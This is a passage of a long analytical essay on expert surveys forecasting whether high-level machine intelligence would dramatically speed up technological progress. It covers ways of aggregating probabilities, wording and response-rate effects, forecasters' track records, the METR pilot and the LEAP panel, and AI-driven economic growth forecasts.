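Everyone who answered the tenfold question gave probabilities for the same two periods, so AI Impacts took the medians directly instead of fitting curves. A fitted curve would be useful only for estimating probabilities for other periods, such as five years. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points, but it eventually rises to 100%, so it would misrepresent anyone who thinks a speed-up may never happen.

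The choice between mean and median does matter here. If the pattern in the timing data also holds for this question, the mean should be above the median at two years and below it at thirty, as it was for superintelligence in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The 2016 quartiles of 5%, 20% and 50% limit what the two-year mean could be. It would be about 19% if every answer were as low as the quartiles allow, about 44% if every answer were as high as they allow, and about 31% if answers were spread evenly within each quarter. So the two-year mean is probably closer to 30% than to the median of 20%.

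The mean seems the better choice for an outsider who wants a single probability to plan with. Researchers who have read the same arguments mostly disagree about how to model the world after HLMI, for example about whether experiments and factories would limit how fast machines make progress. An outsider usually can't tell which model is right, and the mean is designed for that situation. Its main weakness is that people who answer 50% to mean "no idea" pull it toward 50%. The median is less affected by such answers and still describes the typical response well.

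### Whose answers should count for more?

All three summaries so far give every respondent equal weight. With weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ that add up to 1, the mean becomes *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, and the combined odds become *o*₁^*w*₁ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ. The table shows the effect of giving one of our five respondents half the total weight and splitting the rest equally among the other four.

| Who gets half the weight | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
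|---|---|---|
| Nobody (equal weights) | 33% | 21% |
| The respondent who gave 1% | 21% | 7% |
| The respondent who gave 90% | 55% | 50% |

Deciding which experts to trust can matter more than deciding which formula to use. That decision is difficult for the tenfold question because the answer depends partly on AI and partly on how economies, laboratories and governments would respond to it. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's progress. An economist who studies innovation might deserve more weight on the period after high-level machine intelligence arrives, but AI Impacts did not survey economists.

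Nobody has a track record of forecasting what follows HLMI, so weighting experts by track record, though it seems more objective, would have to rely on nearer-term questions. Accuracy on these questions may not separate people with different views about the long run. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, who did slightly better but not by a statistically significant margin. Weights based on those results would have left the balance between the two groups almost unchanged.

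Another approach is to report groups separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives separate estimates for AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people selected for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments). One question was when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A pooled date would depend mainly on how many people from each group took part.

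### When to report the spread

A single number is least useful when opinion splits into camps. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities for full automation of labor (FAOL) near zero and another near 100%. Suppose 51 people answer 2% and 49 answer 98%. The median is 2%, but if two people change sides it becomes 98%. The mean is about 49%, which is far from everyone's answer. Reporting that the group is almost evenly split between 2% and 98% would be far more informative.

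A range is useful even when experts don't split into two camps. Adamczewski recommends reporting the middle half of the answers along with the central estimate. For full automation by 2048, his central estimate is 20%, and the middle half runs from 1% to 60%. He chose the middle half because an interval containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph. The narrow bands in earlier graphs of the survey show how precisely the sample estimates the mean, and he worries that casual readers could mistake them for the range of opinion. He concedes that some of the spread comes from differences in question wording rather than real disagreement.

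Another simple way to show the spread is to give the share of respondents whose estimates meet a threshold. Portfolio reports these shares for the 2024 survey's three questions on extinction or a similar loss of human power. The mean across the three was 18.2%, while 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. For the tenfold question, the equivalent would be the share who gave at least a 50% chance within two years, which was about a quarter in 2016.

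The description of a combined estimate has to match the question the experts were asked. In *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, a reader objected that the institute had presented 23% as the probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The panelists had estimated what share of the panel would say that this scenario fitted best, and the institute corrected its report. The 20% from the tenfold question could be misread in a similar way. It is the median respondent's probability of a speed-up within two years of HLMI, not the share of researchers who expect one.

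## How far the survey answers can be trusted

Every method of combining the answers to the tenfold question takes those answers as given. People commonly doubt them for four reasons: small changes in wording shift the results, most of the people AI Impacts invites don't reply, AI researchers may know little about the wider economy, and some of their earlier forecasts were poor. Much of the evidence for these doubts comes from other parts of the survey, such as the questions about human extinction, and not all of it applies to the tenfold question.

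### Wording

AI Impacts asks about some subjects in more than one way and shows each version to a random group. The best-known difference is the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey between the 50% dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116). The dates Grace and colleagues report for earlier surveys imply gaps of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

The two groups' questions differed in more than their definitions. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL group first forecast the automation of four occupations and named another that they expected to be among the last automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The gap is therefore good evidence that context affects the answers, but we can't tell which part of the context was responsible.

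In his essay *Through a Glass Darkly* in the magazine Asterisk, Scott Alexander suspects that many respondents formed an opinion on the spot. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll, who were more willing to let "gays" than "homosexuals" serve in the military.

Answers also depend on whether a survey fixes the years and asks for probabilities, or fixes the probabilities and asks for years. In 2023, an even chance of HLMI was 34 years away when AI Impacts fixed the years, but 17 years away when it fixed the probabilities. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report that fixing the probabilities shortened timelines by 57% in their 2019 survey. The tenfold question fixes the years, and its medians imply an even chance of a speed-up about 11.5 years after HLMI, if the yearly chance stays constant after the second year. If fixing the probabilities shortened this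 delay by the same proportions, it would be five or six years.

An experiment that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 found a much larger effect. Katja Grace describes it in the methodology FAQ, her reply to critics, which AI Impacts published on October 31, 2025. Karger and colleagues showed a group of lay respondents the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to give the risk that AI would cause human extinction as "1-in-X". The answers were almost a million times lower than with the usual wording. Because the examples and the answer format changed together, we can't tell which caused the drop.

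Grace doubts that the same problem affects her survey much. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. As far as she knows, the effect has been observed only once. She also notes that respondents who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI give similar or slightly higher extinction figures than those who have thought less.

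Difficulty expressing very small percentages would hardly affect the results of the tenfold question. In 2016, about a quarter of respondents gave a chance of 5% or less for the two-year period. Even if all of them had meant one in a million, the median would still be 20%, and the mean would fall by at most 1.25 percentage points. The examples are a greater concern because they might change what people believe as well as how they express it. A respondent who had just read that the pace of technology has rarely changed sharply might lower an answer from 20% to 5%.

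There is no known experiment of this kind on the tenfold question. AI Impacts could run one by giving half the respondents some history of past accelerations, or by asking them about "a factor of three" instead of "a factor of ten". If the medians were the same for both factors, respondents would probably be reacting to the word "dramatically" and ignoring the number. Respondents do sometimes ignore changes in wording. In 2023, AI Impacts added an example about bias to its description of AI safety research for half the respondents, and this did not affect how much priority respondents thought the research should have.

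The existing data allow a partial test of whether context also affects answers to the tenfold question. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 forecast full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so roughly 90 of the 298 people who answered the tenfold question should have been in the FAOL group. If the questions came in the same order as in 2016, these people had just been thinking about occupations. A large difference between their answers and those of the HLMI group would mean that context does have an effect.

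People can misread even a clear definition. AI Impacts tells respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of the report, and the people who checked it missed the mistake. A respondent in a hurry could easily make the same mistake about HLMI and start the two-year period only once machines were in wide use, when a speed-up is much more likely.

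### Who answers

The response rate has fallen with each survey. The table includes the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which sampled researchers from the same conferences as the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

| Survey | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% |
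| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The last step may be slightly smaller than it looks, because AI Impacts excluded bounced emails when it calculated the 15% for 2023. Including them would give 14%.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that a response rate of around 15% is normal. She cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitees. A normal rate can still produce a biased sample. The 85% who didn't reply could in principle hold any views, so trusting the survey requires evidence about why the others replied.

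Some of that evidence is good. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have chosen to take part because of their views on an intelligence explosion. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so the acceleration questions can't have driven many people away. In 2022 Grace also tried several combinations of logos on the invitation, including the logos of AI safety organizations. All got similar response rates, although she says this was not a careful experiment.

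Grace's team also compared the response rates of groups. Women were about a tenth of the researchers invited but replied at about 66% of the overall rate, so they made up roughly 7% of respondents. Even if their average answer to the tenfold question differed from men's by 20 percentage points, correcting the imbalance would move the overall mean by less than one point. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and tended to expect HLMI earlier. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given an earlier date for HLMI, but we can't infer from this how its answers about acceleration would have differed.

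Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part. To estimate the most there could be, she uses a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. If all of them gave the highest answers to the two-year question, removing them would lower the median from 20% to about 17%, assuming the answers were spread as they were in 2016.

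For extinction, Grace tests more directly whether the estimate depends on people with a special interest. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about these impacts gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. She doesn't report the same comparison for acceleration. If respondents who had thought less about the subject also gave 20% and 80%, that would suggest the figures don't depend on people with a special interest, but they might then come mostly from people who have hardly considered the matter.

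Sceptics may also decline to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined the survey say why, and only twelve did. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent harm they expected such research to cause, for example by drawing attention away from present-day problems. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of people are too few to estimate how common this motive is.

Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which is a more serious gap. Payments and reminders can't correct this, since people who don't publish never receive an invitation. Zhang and colleagues also found that, among the people they invited, respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in academia and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work.

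The acceleration answers would probably be higher if more company researchers had taken part in the survey. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth. The effect on the survey could still be small. If company researchers make up a tenth of the field, none of them took part, and their answers would have been 30 points higher on average, including them would raise the mean by three points.

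The views of AI company employees might deserve more weight than their numbers suggest, because they can see unreleased models and know how much their colleagues already rely on AI. However, they also have more to gain, financially and professionally, from believing that AI will transform the economy. Accounting for either factor would require deciding how much weight to give their answers, even if more people responded to the survey.

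### What AI researchers know about the wider economy

The tenfold question assumes HLMI already exists, so it leaves out what AI researchers are best placed to judge, which is whether and when HLMI will be built. Their knowledge still helps with estimating how fast HLMI would then improve and how much computing power each copy would need. It helps much less with estimating how many more inventions the world would get if thinking became plentiful but experiments stayed slow, or how soon firms would use those inventions. An economic historian might start with how long factories took to reorganize around the electric motor, which few machine learning researchers have reason to study.

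In the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant doubted that such a broad group were all experts, let alone experts on the survey's questions. Another replied that the aim was to survey people who publish in machine learning, and that the word "expert" was not meant to imply any special knowledge of risk. That is a fair defence of the survey, but it removes the strongest reason to defer to its figures.

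Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology into AI forecasting, partly to challenge assumptions that AI researchers share. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the 20% and 80% figures. The survey Chivers reports on included economists, but it covered AI advances by 2030, which could fall far short of HLMI, so it can't be used to correct those figures.

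Different kinds of experts can give very different answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which Karger and his team asked several groups for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts, about eight times the 0.38% among superforecasters, and nobody yet knows which group was closer. If economists and AI researchers disagreed as much about acceleration, economists might give a chance of about 3% where AI researchers gave 20%.

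Some of the necessary reasoning requires only a careful reading of the definition of HLMI, not economics. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stresses that "every task" is a very high bar, since it covers physical as well as intellectual work. Machines that meet it could run laboratories, build factories and manage construction sites better and more cheaply than people. A respondent who gives a 20% chance of tenfold faster progress within two years of HLMI needs a reason why such machines would probably not have that effect so soon. A shortage of chips or robots would be a good reason. But a respondent who was picturing a somewhat better chatbot might also give 20%, and that answer would not be about HLMI.

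Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. She argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that guesses from many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the figures as rough estimates that justify closer study. Used this way, the answers to the tenfold question are a good reason to reject the claim that AI researchers consider a rapid speed-up impossible, but they are too rough to justify planning for 20% instead of 10% or 35%.

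### Track record

Earlier surveys included forecasts that we can now check, though only about what AI would be able to do. In 2023 Alexander, with the help of judges, checked the dates by which respondents had given each of 32 milestones an even chance of being reached. For the 2016 survey, six of the dates were too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside respondents' 90% confidence range. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it hadn't.

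The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine milestones had already happened, all sooner than respondents expected, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. For example, an AI called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but respondents didn't expect AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT met another five about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

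The score of nine to none is partly due to Alexander grading in 2023. The earliest date forecast in 2022 was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. Eight results with less than a 10% chance are harder to excuse, because good forecasters should see only about three among 32 milestones. But five of the eight or nine surprises came from a single system, so those five are not independent mistakes. Perhaps most damaging, respondents could barely predict the order of the milestones. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2.

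He suggests that whenever people are asked, they choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, about three for an easy task and fifty for a hard one. If forecasters always gave the same number of years, their dates would have been six years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one, and if they always named the same year, the dates wouldn't have changed. The typical date moved three years later. Grace and colleagues also report that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had since moved later. The 2016 respondents may therefore have succeeded partly because progress happened to match the numbers people like to give.

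On timing questions, this habit makes the predicted dates keep moving later. It wouldn't show in answers to the tenfold question, because that question's two periods start at HLMI rather than at the survey date. So we can't tell from the stable medians whether respondents were guessing.

Asking the same people again can help separate guesses from settled views. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave usable answers that could be matched to their earlier ones. Between the two surveys, their combined 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the change was not statistically significant, and a group average doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds. Still, the shift suggests that even people who had been asked before did not have firmly settled opinions about HLMI.

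Researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time gave a forecast of 2060, close to the 2058 calculated from the 2016 answers, even though the new group had an easier milestone. They forecast when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, which should happen before machines do every task better and more cheaply, the milestone used in 2016. Either researchers expected slower progress by 2019 than they had in 2016, or the definition made little difference to their answers.

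#### Why milestones can't test the tenfold answers

The milestone forecasts were about how soon AI would gain an ability, while the tenfold question asks respondents to assume that HLMI already exists. Someone could be decades wrong about when HLMI arrives and still be right about what follows. The underestimates in the 2022 results therefore suggest that 20% is too low only to the extent that the same caution made respondents underestimate how fast AI would go on improving after HLMI. Even perfect milestone forecasts would be little evidence that respondents understand how firms, laboratories and regulators would react.

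No one can score the tenfold answers yet, because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) doesn't exist. If it arrived in 2042, the year by which the 2024 survey gave it a 50% chance of arriving, the two-year answers could be checked in 2044 and the thirty-year answers in 2072. Even then, there would be only one outcome to check. If two years passed without a tenfold speed-up, someone who had answered 20% would have given that result an 80% chance, and someone who had answered 50% would have given it a 50% chance. The ratio between those chances is 1.6, which is weak evidence that the first person was the better forecaster.

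Sarma and colleagues say the lack of resolved forecasts is one of the field's main weaknesses, and they recommend asking more conditional questions. Such questions could be tested sooner if their conditions were closer to being met. In 2016, for example, AI Impacts could have asked how likely programmers were to produce software twice as fast within two years of AI being able to write simple Python code. Alexander's judges decided that AI reached that milestone in 2021, so the forecast could have been checked in 2023.

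## Forecasts of faster AI progress in measurable terms, 2025 to 2026

Forecasters can be scored within a few years only if their question names a quantity and a date. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote such a question about the speed of AI progress and tested it in a small pilot survey, which METR published in August 2025. The institute has since asked a much larger panel other dated questions, including some about economic growth.

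### The METR pilot

Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. METR chose the experts for their technical research in machine learning or their experience forecasting AI progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three others had done machine learning research. The remaining three were presumably chosen for their forecasting experience.

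Participants estimated the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had achieved certain results in AI research by 2027. They also wrote down their reasons.

#### What counts as a threefold speed-up

METR measures AI progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. To compare an old model with a new one, METR asks how much more computing power the old model's developers would have needed to match the new one using the algorithms of their own time, with about three months to adapt. If the new model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

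A threefold speed-up happens if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. Because this growth compounds, tripling its rate means cubing the yearly factor. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have grown a millionfold, and matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year.

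The last two-year period that qualifies starts at the beginning of 2027, though the speed-up could come later. A year at the old pace followed by a year at five times that pace would also produce six years of progress. Any cause counts, so an enormous increase in spending on chips would qualify even if AI did none of the research. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely. They thought a large acceleration was most likely in post-training, the work that developers do on a model after its main round of training.

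The definition is imprecise. It relies on a hypothetical panel of experts judging the models' economic value, because no single benchmark can fairly compare a weak model with a far stronger one. METR also saw signs in the participants' written reasons that they had understood the definition differently.

#### The probabilities

| Assumption | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
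| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

When both groups assumed the same result, the gap between their medians shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR mentions no discussion between the groups. It concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about a speed-up.

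But almost all the movement came from the superforecasters. Suppose one person held both expert medians and gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding at the month-long projects. For their overall forecast of a speed-up to be 20%, they would have to give it a 19.5% chance even if AI failed at the projects. Learning the result would then barely change this person's forecast, which is odd for a test of whether AI can do AI research. Many experts may already have expected AI to succeed, or individual changes may have cancelled out in the median.

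Participants also considered RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought that scores above human level on it would be very informative, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. One participant wrote that novelty and open-ended planning seem important for speeding up AI research and that RE-Bench doesn't capture them well. The groups disagreed more about what it would mean if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The expert participants thought this would make a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

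#### Effects on society

METR also asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed that AI progress would speed up threefold or even tenfold, so the assumption didn't bring them closer together. Doubling both estimates, for example, would turn 18% into 36% and 0.5% into 1%, which would also double the gap in percentage points. In their written reasons, experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and they doubted that AGI would change energy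 use so much, because they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention to limit it.

#### How much eighteen people can show

METR calls the results only "suggestive evidence" and says that its experts don't represent AI experts in general. Some of the medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more. If the eight experts had been a random sample of some larger group, a 93% confidence interval for that group's median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, so the difference between 20% and 8% could easily be chance. The disagreement over extreme events is harder to attribute to chance, because it was very large and appeared in all four cases.

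### Why the pilot and the tenfold question don't share a scale

The experts' 20% happens to equal the median two-year answer to the tenfold question, but the two figures are about different events.

| | METR pilot | Tenfold question |
|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | AI progress, measured by effective compute | Technological progress in general |
| By how much | Threefold | "Dramatically", for example tenfold | 
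| Compared with | 2018 to 2024 | Not stated |
| For how long | Two years | Not stated |
| Condition | None, or a research result by 2027 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists |
| Deadline | Before 2029 | Two or thirty years after HLMI |

A threefold speed-up is at least as likely as a tenfold one if both apply to the same thing, but here the first applies to AI progress and the second to technology in general. Either could happen without the other, so the probability of one sets no limit on the probability of the other. AI progress could speed up while other technology did not. Technology in general could also become ten times faster after AI progress had slowed, if HLMI already existed and firms were running huge numbers of copies of it.

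A researcher who expects HLMI in 2060 and a very rapid speed-up after it could, without contradiction, assign 1% to the pilot's event and 90% to the tenfold question's two-year period. A colleague who expects AI companies to automate their research by 2027, but thinks factories and clinical trials will hold everything else back, could equally answer 60% and 5% without contradiction.

The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Multiplying this by the two-year answer of 20% gives a 2% chance that HLMI arrives by 2027 and a dramatic speed-up follows by 2029. This estimate is not conditional on HLMI, and its deadline roughly matches the pilot's. The remaining difference between 2% and 20% combines the effects of a higher threshold and of asking about all technology, and we can't tell from either survey how much is due to each.

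### The rapid scenario and the disputed 23%

The institute's larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

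In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can do years of research in days or weeks, outperform any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. Doing three years of research in three weeks would make that project 52 times faster, but the scenario doesn't imply that technology as a whole would advance 52 times faster, because it describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

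Critics pointed out that Murphy and colleagues had presented the average answers, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as probabilities. They were forecasts of the share of panelists who would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. An expected share can differ greatly from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

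To see how far apart the two numbers can be, let *p* be the probability that progress is rapid. Let *a* be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it were, and *b* the share who would choose it if it were not. The expected share is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

The institute scores answers by their squared error, so a panelist does best by reporting this expected share. If the answer is 23%, *p* must be (0.23 − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

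| Would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid (*a*) | Would choose it otherwise (*b*) | Implied probability of rapid progress (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The 23% is a probability of rapid progress only if panelists expect the panel to judge perfectly, or if errors in the two directions cancel out. Some panelists may also have misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster later said he had, so the published average probably mixes the two kinds of answer.

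The institute's researchers corrected the wording but defended the design. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast of the scenario, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. They also trusted the panel's joint judgement more than any one member's, and pointed out that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, not on this question alone.

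Their defence justifies asking about the vote, but it doesn't make the vote a probability. The institute could have asked panelists for both, as one critic suggested.

Another objection was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists could not choose a slower one. A coauthor of the report replied that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That answers the objection, but it means "rapid" could be the best match even in a world where AI still needs months for a large research project. So even if the 23% was measured correctly, it would overstate the chance that everything in the rapid scenario comes true.

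### The panel's change of view in 2026

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds, which the published medians for the tenfold question cannot. In its first survey and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change on the scale of the rise of humans.

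The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did and ended up close to them. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. In 2026 the average expert gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, a total of 35%.

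About three quarters of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. The upward shift in the averages is therefore the net result of sizeable changes in both directions. The shift is in the expected size of AI's effects, not the rate of progress. AI could become as important as electricity by 2040 through the gradual spread of existing systems, with no increase in the rate of invention.

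Some of the panel's nearer forecasts have already turned out too low. In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had between them solved three. The improvement was therefore smaller than it looks in percentages, but it still came about five years earlier than forecast. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. This is some reason to think that such groups' forecasts of AI progress are too cautious, though doing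 well on a benchmark sooner than expected is not the same as progress speeding up threefold.

### Economic growth as a stand-in

Effective compute is too narrow to represent technology in general. Economic growth is broader, and governments already publish figures for it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of US growth from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave one forecast without conditions and another assuming that AI progress by 2030 matched the rapid scenario.

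The table gives median forecasts of average annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for 2045 to 2049. The last column gives the median low and high estimates. Each forecaster saw a 10% chance that growth would be below their low estimate and a 10% chance that it would be above their high estimate.

| Group | All things considered | Assuming the rapid scenario | Low and high estimates in the rapid scenario |
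|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Growth was about 2.4% at the time of the survey, so a tenfold rate would be 24%. Even the AI experts' median in the rapid scenario is only a little over twice the current rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) calculates that growth of 3.5% would still make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than under the economists' ordinary forecast, and notes that the country last had a ten-year period of growth above 3.5% from 1992 to 2001.

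Total factor productivity is a closer measure of technological progress because it excludes growth that comes from more workers and capital. It was growing at about 1% a year. For the late 2040s, economists and AI experts both gave a median forecast of 2.5% a year in the rapid scenario, about two and a half times that rate.

This is hard to reconcile with the median thirty-year answer to the tenfold question, an 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up. The rapid scenario is less advanced than HLMI, because AI surpasses people at most tasks instead of all of them, and the forecast period ends twenty years after 2030. Those differences might explain part of the gap. But if the researchers who answered the tenfold question had productivity in mind, they expected far more from HLMI than economists or AI experts expected from a fairly similar technology. It seems at least as likely that many of them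 were thinking of inventions and abilities, which could multiply long before they affected productivity statistics.

#### Forecasts of very fast growth

Very fast growth appears mostly at the upper end of the forecasts. When Karger and colleagues combined the full range of economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, there was a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year in the late 2040s. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average chance of 14%, and multiplying the two gives about a 1.4% chance of rapid AI progress followed by growth that fast. This figure is rough, partly because participants were judging which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so the 14% has some of the same problems as the disputed 23%. AI experts put more weight on very fast growth. The 90th percentile of their combined forecast reached 10% a year, the ceiling Karger and colleagues set to limit the effect of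 extreme answers, and some AI experts forecast growth well above it.

Only 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey, a much lower rate than in any of the AI Impacts surveys. The survey took about eight hours on average, which probably put off many people with little interest in the subject. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent, which made little difference, but they couldn't adjust for interest in AI.

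Outside the panels, two researchers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labor (2024, cited in Karger and colleagues). In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15% a year. They also model a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The extreme scenario illustrates what their assumptions would lead to, not how likely they think it is.

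#### What growth forecasts miss

Experts disagree mostly about what advanced AI would do to the economy, so someone who forecasts low growth may still expect fast AI progress. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a summary of the survey in which only 5.2% of the variance was between the AI scenarios and the rest was among people assuming the same scenario.

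The economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as a reason for their low forecasts, and pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has. Others thought that large numbers of people leaving work could hold GDP down even as machines improved.

GDP might also stop being a useful measure when progress is fastest. Some respondents in the fifth with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 doubted that American GDP would still mean much in a radically changed world. They wondered whether it would include economic activity in space, or whether the United States would still exist.

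## Why experts disagree about acceleration: interviews and models

Most surveys of acceleration collect many estimates but few of the reasons behind them. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues focused on the reasons, interviewing 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about whether AI would automate AI research and what would follow. Other researchers have expressed the same disagreement in a growth model whose outcome depends mainly on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

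### Twenty-five interviews

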